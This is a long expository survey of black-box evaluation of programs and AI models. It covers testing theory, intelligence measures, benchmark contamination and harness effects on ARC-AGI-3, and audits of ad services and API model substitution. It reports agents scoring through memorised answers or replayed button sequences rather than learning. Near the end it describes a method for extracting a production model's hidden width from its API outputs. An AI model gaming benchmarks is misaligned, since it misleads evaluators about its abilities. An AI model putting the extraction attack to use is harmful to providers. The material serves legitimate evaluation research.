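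The general proof replaces the count of 1s with any property that is sensitive enough. This means that some function, computable by a fairly small circuit, gains or loses the property if its output changes at any one of a very large number of inputs. The procedure combines this function with the unknown circuit so that one randomly chosen output changes if the circuit can return a 1, then checks whether the function has gained or lost the property. Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that such a counterexample to the hypothesis would make Circuit-SAT solvable by circuits far smaller than 2^*n*, although the method might need separate preparation for each input length.

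For simpler kinds of program, they could answer their title's question outright. Looking inside certainly helps when the program amounts to a flowchart that checks input bits one at a time and never checks the same bit twice on one route. To find an input that returns 1, a reader only has to trace a route to an exit marked 1, while a tester with only queries may need exponentially many. Reading the code helps little with formulas that use each input bit once and contain only "and" and "or", since a tester can reconstruct them with a number of queries proportional to at most the square of the number of inputs, as Dana Angluin and colleagues had shown.

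Chapman and Williams instead studied the hypothesis with weaker readers. They proved, for example, that readers limited to a small, fixed number of layers of logic gates cannot decide any non-trivial property of the behaviour of general circuits. Their proof resembles Rice's. They choose a calculation that is too hard for the reader and build a circuit that performs it, then behaves in one of two ways depending on the result. A reader that could tell the two behaviours apart could therefore do the calculation.

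The original hypothesis was still a major open problem when Chapman and Williams wrote in 2021. Impagliazzo and colleagues had asked whether their conjecture would follow from the sensitivity conjecture, which says that every property requiring many queries is highly sensitive somewhere. Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture in 2019, but his proof does not complete their argument, because the function at which the property is sensitive might have no small circuit.

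### When reading the code pays

A tester can learn little about a particular program from the theorems about all programs, because its programmers may have written it to be easy to analyse. Littlewood and Strigini recommend doing this for critical systems. They advise designers to keep the safety functions in small, separate units, to change trusted designs only a little at a time, and to look specifically for dangerous failures instead of every departure from the specification. But in 1993 they knew of no application simple and well understood enough for a proof to give practically complete assurance about its software.

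Reading the code can also make tests more informative. If the code shows that a turnstile stores a single bit, the turnstile has at most two states, and the three tests of the W-method are enough to prove that it works correctly. Without the code, the tester has to guess how many extra states to allow for.

The sticking counter shows why knowing a limit on a program's size is often not enough. Its eight bits allow 256 states, 254 more than a correct parity program needs. A tester who knew only the number of states could still use the W-method, but would need about 10^77 input sequences. After reading the line that makes the counter stick at 255, the tester needs only one, a run of 256 1s.

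## Scoring one program across many environments, from 2007 to today

A specification for one job or a rating for one game doesn't help much in judging a program that people hope to use for almost anything. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposed a single score for how well a program does across every environment that a computer could simulate. The score depends only on behaviour, so two programs whose behaviour is indistinguishable always get the same score.

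The program, which they call the agent, takes turns with an environment. It sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A chess opponent can be an environment, with a reward for checkmate, and so can a maze or a simulated market. The score of an agent *π* is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over all the environments *μ*. *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in *μ*, averaged over any chance events. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so *V* lies between 0 and 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description in some fixed programming language. Each extra bit halves the weight of an environment. The reason for this weighting is Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

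### A toy case with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments. Each has a left and a right button, and every correct press earns an equal share of the total reward. In the first, left is always correct. In the second, the correct button alternates, starting with left. In the third, the correct order is left, right, right, left, over and over. The table gives the expected rewards of three agents; the learner's figures are invented.

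| Agent | Always left (2 bits, weight 1/4) | Alternating (3 bits, weight 1/8) | Left, right, right, left (5 bits, weight 1/32) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses left every time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.328 |
| Learns from its rewards | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.344 |
| Repeats left, right, right, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.219 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.6/32, or about 0.344. It comes first because it does fairly well everywhere. The agent that only presses left is close behind, because the simplest environment has more than half the total weight.

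Suppose a different programming language needs 2 bits to describe the four-step pattern and 5 bits to describe "always left". The agents haven't changed, but their scores become 0.219, 0.278 and 0.328, so the agent that blindly repeats the pattern now comes first.

### Two objections to the measure

Nobody can compute the true score. It covers infinitely many environments, and no program can find the shortest description of every one of them, because no algorithm can always tell whether a shorter candidate program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that estimates can approach the right value but nobody can tell how close they are.

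The dependence on language is a more serious problem, because a faster computer would not fix it. A program that translates one general-purpose language into another adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, so description lengths in the two languages can differ only by a limited amount. But that limit is loose. If the translator is 100 bits long, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of about 10^30.

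In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any computable way of behaving, however stupid, some language for describing environments gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a language gives short descriptions to environments that permanently stop giving reward once the agent departs from the chosen behaviour. An agent that explores then loses almost all the reward it could have earned. The proof uses languages that nobody would choose in practice, but no theorem singles out a natural one.

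The weights also need a justification. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights. Someone who wants a program to schedule operations in a hospital has no obvious reason to care most about the environments with the shortest descriptions.

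### Testing people and a simple program together

Legg and Veness avoided the search for shortest descriptions by generating environments as random programs in a very small language, in effect tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of *L* bits then appears with probability 2^(−*L*), so short programs appear often and a plain average over the sample approximates the weighted sum. More sophisticated learning programs generally scored higher, as they should. The choice of language still affects every score.

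Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test meant to work for people, animals and machines. An examiner could stop it at any time, but the estimate of intelligence would improve the longer it ran. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version on a small group of people and on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The subjects moved between connected cells, where one object left rewards and another left penalties. A subject that moved at random would score zero on average. People saw the cells on a screen, while Q-learning received them as symbols.

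The people and the Q-learning algorithm got similar average scores. Hardly anyone would conclude that Q-learning was about as intelligent as a person, so the result counts against the test. A companion paper, *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011), found that Q-learning did worse as the environments became more complex. Its scores therefore reflected the complexity of the environments, but the test missed most of what separates people from the algorithm.

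Several features of the test may explain this. The test consisted mainly of simple environments, and a table of estimates is enough to handle many of them. Each exercise also started afresh, so people gained little from their ability to carry knowledge from one task to another. Environments generated at random also rarely contain anyone to cooperate or compete with.

Ordinary intelligence tests are not suitable measures of machine intelligence. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and Dowe wrote a short program that scored around the human average on several IQ tests, although it could do nothing else. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also rejected chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as measures of machine intelligence, because each is a single specific task.

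### Fifty-five Atari games

In 2013 Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling took a more practical approach with the Arcade Learning Environment. It lets a program play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen image, chooses among up to 18 combinations of joystick and button, and gets the game's points as its reward. Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their learning methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others.

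The games do not cover all environments. Their advantage is that their designers made them to interest human players and knew nothing about the programs that would later play them.

Points in different games are not comparable, so researchers usually convert them into a human-normalised score:

100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the average score from pressing buttons at random. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published results for DQN, a neural network that learned to play 49 of the games from the screen. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, random play scored 1.7, a professional games tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's score relative to the tester's was therefore (401.2 − 1.7)/(31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must explore for a long time before earning any points, DQN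 scored 0%.

The average of those two results is 664%, which is not close to the result in either game. DQN's best result, about 2,500% in *Video Pinball*, added more than 50 percentage points to its average over all 49 games. Many researchers switched to the median, but the median hides failures. In a set of 57 games, an agent can score nothing in 28 without affecting the median.

The human benchmark is also weak, because the tester had practised each game for only about two hours. Marin Toromanoff and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that world records are far higher. Replacing the tester's score in the formula with the *Breakout* record of 864 points lowers DQN's result on that game from 1,327% to 46%.

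### Agents that learned less than their scores suggested

The original Atari games contain almost no randomness. Bellemare and colleagues exploited this in a program named the Brute, which searches for a sequence of button presses that scores well and then replays it without using any input from the screen. The Brute scored higher than learning agents in many games. In 2018 Marlos Machado and colleagues recommended that the console repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, in place of its new choice, which makes a fixed sequence unreliable.

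An agent that responds to the screen may still depend on details that a person would ignore. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious trained a leading type of learning agent on *Breakout* until it played well, then moved the paddle up a few pixels. The agent lost nearly all its points. The team's own program, which built a model of how objects affect one another, kept playing well, though it had the advantage of receiving the objects' positions instead of raw pixels.

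Later agents raised the scores without removing this weakness. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, trained separately for each game, beat the human tester in all 57 games of the usual set. In 2025 Quentin Delfosse and colleagues simplified Atari games and found that trained agents often did much worse, while people did not. Simplifying the games was enough to expose this problem, whereas exposing KataGo's trouble with rings required a trained adversary.

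### Chollet's argument about practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer François Chollet argued that all such scores measure skill when they should measure the ability to learn. A program can be skilled because its designers built in knowledge of the task, because it practised a great deal, or because it learns well, and a score doesn't separate the three. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, developers can raise a program to almost any level of skill without improving its ability to learn something new.

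Chollet defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, his measure averages the following ratio over a range of tasks:

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how far a task goes beyond what the system has already seen. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same score on a task, the one that needed ten attempts ranks far above the one that needed ten million. His exact definitions again use the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute this measure either.

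His argument poses a particular problem for a tester who sees only a program's inputs and outputs. A correct answer looks the same whether the program worked it out or had stored it, like the lookup tables in philosophers' thought experiments. The tester needs the program's history to know how much it practised. Without it, the tester can set tasks that nobody could have practised.

Chollet therefore published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a set of a thousand puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet kept some of the puzzles secret.

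One objection to Chollet's measure is that experience is part of what makes people capable. An employer who needs a translation gains nothing from knowing how few examples the translator learned from. I think an ordinary score is useful for judging how well a program does a known job, and Chollet's measure for guessing how it will cope with an unfamiliar one.

### Answers in the training data

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. It is the extreme case of practising for a test, and a common risk for language models because they train on so much of the public internet.

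In 2025, Shanchao Liang, Spandan Garg and Roshanak Zilouchian Moghaddam tested for memorisation using only models' inputs and outputs. They studied SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model has to repair real bugs in public software projects. They gave models the bug report without the project's files and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% correct for SWE-bench tasks, but 53% for projects outside the benchmark. Bug reports often contain clues, which explains some of the success in both groups. The gap suggests memorisation, though the popularity of the SWE-bench projects may also have made models more accurate on them.

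In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the benchmark, after finding more direct evidence. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or specific details of the problem, for some of the tasks.

This problem also affected Chollet's own puzzles. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the tests, sends models each grid as rows of digits and does not mention colours. Yet in its reasoning about one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colours for the digits, such as green for 3. It must have trained on ARC material and learned the code there, though this does not show that it had memorised the secret puzzles. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concluded that leading models at the time could still reason only in areas their knowledge covered.

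By November 2026, the older puzzles could no longer distinguish between the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games on a 64 by 64 grid. The games come with no instructions and no stated goal. The AI model has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, much like Ashby's engineer with the sealed box. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are semi-private and for the organisers' evaluations, and 55 are private and for a competition.

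*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency, in Chollet's sense, by counting actions. The organisers compare how many actions a model needs to finish each level with how many a person needed when playing the game for the first time. The penalty is quadratic, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets a hundredth. Later levels count for more. A score of 1% can therefore come from a model that finishes every level with ten times as many actions as the person, or from one that finishes almost no levels.

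This count covers what happens after a model starts a game but leaves out its earlier training, which is part of Chollet's ratio. A company that trained its model on thousands of similar games would lose no points for it. Hiding the test games only prevents practice on those exact games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the games' rules as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning its moves.

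Programs that did well on the older puzzles did not always do well on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 2.55% on the same two tests.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra also scored 62.7% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

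| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for the last two models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%. The choice of harness therefore affects the models' ranking as well as their scores.

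Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with no reasoning, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The best run cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter. In games that the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the adapter. TNW notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

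OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when the software retained the model's reasoning and condensed older material. The official score was 7.8%, but a tripling to 38.3% implies a starting score of about 13%, so the two settings may not explain the whole difference between the official score and OpenAI's.

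Chollet replied that general settings open to every customer were fair, but software made for the benchmark was not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This seems right for anyone who wants to know what customers can get from a model. A score describes the model and its harness together, so scores from the two harnesses describe different systems. Claude Opus 5, for instance, had scored 30.2%, but it cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

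Scores from the competition on the private games are less likely to be contaminated, because entrants' programs run without internet access and no company's servers ever receive the games. Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won in December 2026 with 72.56%. At the halfway stage, the team had led with a small language model that played by writing and running Python code, which ARC Prize (2026) describes as treating each game like a coding problem.

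*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short runs of actions, then save the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses in files. The system does not train on the test games. A program can thus work out many unfamiliar games from a few experiments, even without the largest models.

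### Contests between language models

Games against an opponent are harder to contaminate than a list of questions, because the opponent keeps producing new positions. In August 2025 Google and its data-science platform Kaggle opened Game Arena, where language models play one another. OpenAI's o3 won the opening chess exhibition. Chessdom reports that for the full ranking each pair of models played more than 40 games, receiving the position as text, with no tools and no check on whether a move was legal.

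Forty games without draws give a win rate with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so they show which of two models is stronger only when the difference is large. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a plan for more than a hundred games per pairing, which would reduce the margin to 10 points.

A ranking among language models also doesn't show how well any of them plays. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. Those models predate GPT-6, so the result is weak evidence about the best models now.

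In early 2026 Game Arena added poker and Werewolf, in which players talk to try to identify the secret enemies among them. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) explains that poker tests how models handle uncertainty about hidden cards. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then led every ranking, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Google was both an organiser and the winner, although the rules of poker leave an organiser less room to favour a model than a judged contest does.

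### Combining the scores again

Some organisations now combine many benchmarks into one number, so they again have to decide how much weight to give each one. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on its combined index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. According to TNW, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra five points behind.

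Both results may be correct. Fable 5.1 is also ahead on Epoch AI's separate index for software engineering, by 167 to 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. An index that gives more weight to programming will favour Fable, much as changing the description language moved the pattern-repeating agent from last place to first.

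## Examining deployed AI services through their interfaces, from 2013 to today

A benchmark measures how a model performs on prepared tasks, but it doesn't show how a working service treats its users, which may depend on who they seem to be and what they did before. Companies rarely let outsiders read the code behind such a service, so outsiders experiment on it through the same web pages and programming interfaces that customers use. They change one feature of the input, keep everything else the same or randomize it, and compare the outputs.

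In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney published an early experiment of this kind. A search for her own name had brought up an advertisement falsely suggesting that she had an arrest record. She searched for more than 2,000 names on two websites and found that such ads appeared more often with first names common among black Americans than with those common among white Americans.

### A thousand simulated job seekers

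Sweeney had to work out herself that "arrest" was the word to look for. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) describes AdFisher, a program that looks for differences automatically. The researchers used it to study the ads that Google places on other companies' websites. Their best-known experiment, in May 2014, tested whether job seekers' gender affected the ads they saw.

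1. AdFisher opened ten new browsers with no history, each representing one user. On Google's Ad Settings page, it set the gender of five of them, chosen at random, to female and the other five to male.
2. All ten visited 100 popular employment websites, then collected the text ads that Google showed them on the Times of India site.
3. AdFisher repeated this for 100 blocks of ten, which gave 1,000 simulated users and 43,393 ads.
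4. It used 900 of the users to train a classifier, a program that predicts a user's gender setting from the ads. For the other 100 users, the classifier was right 93% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

AdFisher used a permutation test to check that this was not luck. If the gender setting had no effect, the labels "female" and "male" would be arbitrary, and shuffling them would usually give a similar accuracy. AdFisher shuffled the labels a million times, only within blocks, because Google's ads change from hour to hour. The probability of doing so well by chance was below 0.00005, even after correcting for the five gender experiments.

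The two ads that best identified the simulated men came from a coaching service for people seeking executive jobs that paid over $200,000. Google showed these ads 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women.

The other four gender experiments found no significant difference. When Datta and colleagues repeated the original design in July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, all to male users, which was too few to establish an effect. The May result shows that the service treated the two groups differently at one time and on one site, but it gives little indication of how common such differences were.

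AdFisher also tested what Google told users about its ads. In another group of 1,000 simulated users, half visited websites about substance abuse. That half then saw ads for one rehabilitation centre more than 3,000 times, while the other half never saw them. The Ad Settings page, where Google listed the interests it had inferred for each user, stayed empty for both halves.

### What the experiment could not say about cause

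Because AdFisher assigned gender at random, the gender setting very likely caused the difference in job ads. The experiment cannot show who or what produced that effect. The coaching service may have asked for male users, or Google's software may have learned that men clicked on the ads more often. Other advertisers may have paid more to reach women, leaving less space for the coaching ads. Datta and colleagues considered the outcome discriminatory whatever the explanation, but they did not blame any particular company.

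Outsiders who place ads themselves can rule out some explanations for who sees them. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads on Facebook and requested the same audience for all of them, so the advertiser's choice of audience could not explain differences in who saw the ads. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female.

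Results from simulated users may not apply to real people, who have long browsing histories and many interests. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that data donated by real users gives a more realistic picture of what a service shows them. But investigators can't assign a donor's gender or history at random, so donated data makes causes harder to establish.

### Studying machines as biologists study animals

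In 2019 Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed in *Machine behaviour* that experiments like these should form a new scientific field. They observed that the people who studied AI systems were mostly the people who built them. Builders usually check whether a system does its intended job well, and rarely have training in behavioural experiments. Social scientists and biologists have that training but often lack the technical knowledge. Nick Obradovich, one of the 23 authors, explained in Information Age's *It’s time to study machine behaviour across disciplines, finds MIT paper* that the idea was to borrow methods for studying "black box agents, such as humans and fish".

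The proposal adapts four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour. Applied to the job ads, they might look like this:

| Tinbergen's question | For a bird's song | For the job ads |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What makes the bird sing now? | What rule selected the ad for this user? |
| Development | How did this bird learn the song? | What data shaped the rule? |
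| Function | How does singing help the bird survive or breed? | What keeps the rule in use, such as income from clicks? |
| Evolution | How did the song arise in the species? | What did the system inherit from earlier ones? |

AdFisher's experiment showed that the rule responded to gender, which answers only part of the question about mechanism. Answering the questions about development and evolution usually requires company records as well as queries. The comparison with animals is also limited in practice, because a company can replace its software overnight, while a species takes generations to change.

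### Testing without knowing the right answer

AdFisher could compare two groups without knowing which ads anyone should see. Testers of many other programs don't know the right output either. In "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" (1982), Elaine Weyuker observed that theories of testing usually assume an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. But people often write programs because they don't know the answer. A tester can compare the output with that of a second, separately written program, but both programs may contain the same mistake.

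In 1998 T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs instead of each output on its own. Suppose a program calculates sines. The tester may not know the sine of 1.3 to twelve decimal places, but does know that the sine of *x* equals the sine of π − *x*. If the program's results for 1.3 and π − 1.3 differ by more than a small rounding error, at least one is wrong.

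Agreement is weaker evidence, since a program that returns 0 for every input also passes. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved how often a faulty program will fail their test for linear functions, which checks a relation of this kind, but most metamorphic relations have no such guarantee.

Black-box analysis suits language software because the right output is often a matter of judgement. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Tongshuang Wu, Carlos Guestrin and Sameer Singh published CheckList, a method and set of tools for testing such software. They used it to test commercial services that classify text as positive or negative. The table shows three of the results for Google's service.

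| Kind of test | Example | Requirement | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A negated positive statement, such as "I can't say I recommend the food" | The service must call it negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a message to an airline | The judgement must stay the same | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Adding "You are lame" to a complaint | The judgement must not become more positive | 34.6% |

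The last two tests are metamorphic, so testers can run them on thousands of real messages without labelling them. The minimum functionality test needs a known answer, but it catches faults that the others miss. For example, a service that called every text neutral would pass every invariance test. The failure rates depend on the examples that Ribeiro and colleagues chose, so they don't show how often the service was wrong for its customers.

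In 2025 Steven Cho, Stefano Ruberto and Valerio Terragni collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from earlier research. They implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three large language models. Such relations are less reliable for language than for mathematical functions such as sine. Replacing a word with a synonym can change what a sentence means, in which case a different answer may be correct. A model whose output is partly random may also give different answers to the same question.

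### The dispute over whether GPT-4 got worse

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

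All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A program that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score 0%, although neither can recognise a prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this criticism in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, and tested both versions of GPT-4 on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task, and that the paper had found a change in behaviour but no loss of capability.

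Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite.

A very simple rule would match the March score, so the score does not by itself show real skill. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that labels such numbers composite and all others prime would get every prime right and 67% of the composites, or about 84% overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded this shortcut by using only composites with no factor below 30. They also noticed that the March version often listed a number's possible factors and stated that none divided it, without doing any division.

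Another task in the revised paper gives better evidence about what changed. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, and the March score was too high to come from always giving the same answer. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average answer shrank from 2,164 characters to ten. Without the request for reasoning, the two versions scored about the same, 27% in March and 32% in June.

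The June version had therefore mostly stopped writing out its working when this prompt asked for it. The experiment doesn't show whether a different prompt would have restored the old performance. Failures with one prompt can't show that a model has lost an ability, because a success with another prompt would show that it still has it. A company whose product relied on the March behaviour would have had much the same problem whether or not the ability remained.

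Comparing two dated versions shows that something changed but not when. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that repeatedly recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily.

### Checking which model a provider serves

Programs usually access a language model through an application programming interface (API). Many companies sell access to the same openly published models, and a provider can save money by running a compressed version or a cheaper model under the same name. A customer who sees only the output text may not notice the substitution.

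Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each because the replies vary. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The tester then calculates

*D* = *S*(trusted, trusted) + *S*(provider, provider) − 2 × *S*(trusted, provider)

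where each *S* is the average similarity between two different replies to the same prompt from the sources in brackets. If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose instead that two trusted replies match at 12 positions on average, two of the provider's replies at 14, and one of each at 9. Then *D* is 12 + 14 − 18, or 8. A permutation test, like AdFisher's, can show whether chance could explain a value that large.

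In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test typically detected compression or hidden watermarks 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the models Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

A difference does not prove that a provider swapped the model, because compression, different settings or a programming error can also change the replies. The test can show that the replies don't match the trusted copy, but it can't identify the model that produced them. Some of the differences were as large as an entirely different model would produce.

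Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had written a text. After training on 10,000 texts from each model, it identified the source of new texts 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words hardly reduced the accuracy, which means that much of the evidence was in each model's choice of words. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. When the task was to distinguish four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, accuracy was only 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The classifier could choose only from a fixed list, so it would have attributed a text from a sixth model to one of the five.

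Selling one model under another's name can undermine research as well as cheat customers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official services are unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as evidence that the model was substituted, but not as proof. They did not examine the other 14 services in the same depth.

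### Newer tests and partial substitution

Researchers have since tried to reduce false accusations. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different model 78% of the time. It flagged the same model only 8% of the time after a small change in the randomness of its replies, but 60% of the time when the randomness was removed altogether. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, reports detecting all 155 substitutions tried, with no false alarms in 16 honest cases. However, a test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest providers would still have about a 44% chance of raising no false alarms in 16 cases.

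A provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that requires the advertised model's weights.

1. The tester uses those weights to calculate how improbable each reply is, compared with what the model would typically write. The result is a score in standard deviations.
2. The tester finds the level of randomness that brings the average score closest to zero. This allows for an honest provider's choice of settings, which tends to affect all the replies.
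3. The tester counts the replies that still score above 3, and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would explain.

When about 20 of 200 requests went to a cheaper or older model, the test detected the main substitutes at rates from 33% to 100%. It was least successful with short replies from a model of the same size and family. Gao and colleagues' test detected none of the cases on which the two were compared, although *API-TAIL* used its own adaptation of that test. *API-TAIL*'s test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. It failed completely with long replies from one source, the previous version of Qwen on its developer's own platform.

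### Measuring a hidden layer from outside

Outputs can sometimes reveal an exact fact about a model's design. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state, by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token it could write next. The number *h*, called the hidden width, is often related to the model's overall size, which many companies keep secret.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found a way to measure a language model's width, the number of values in its hidden state. Suppose a tiny model has a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, and turns the hidden state (*a*, *b*) into the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The tester sees only the last column of this table.

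| Prompt | Hidden state | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, −1 |
| Third | (2, 3) | 2, 3, 5, −1 |

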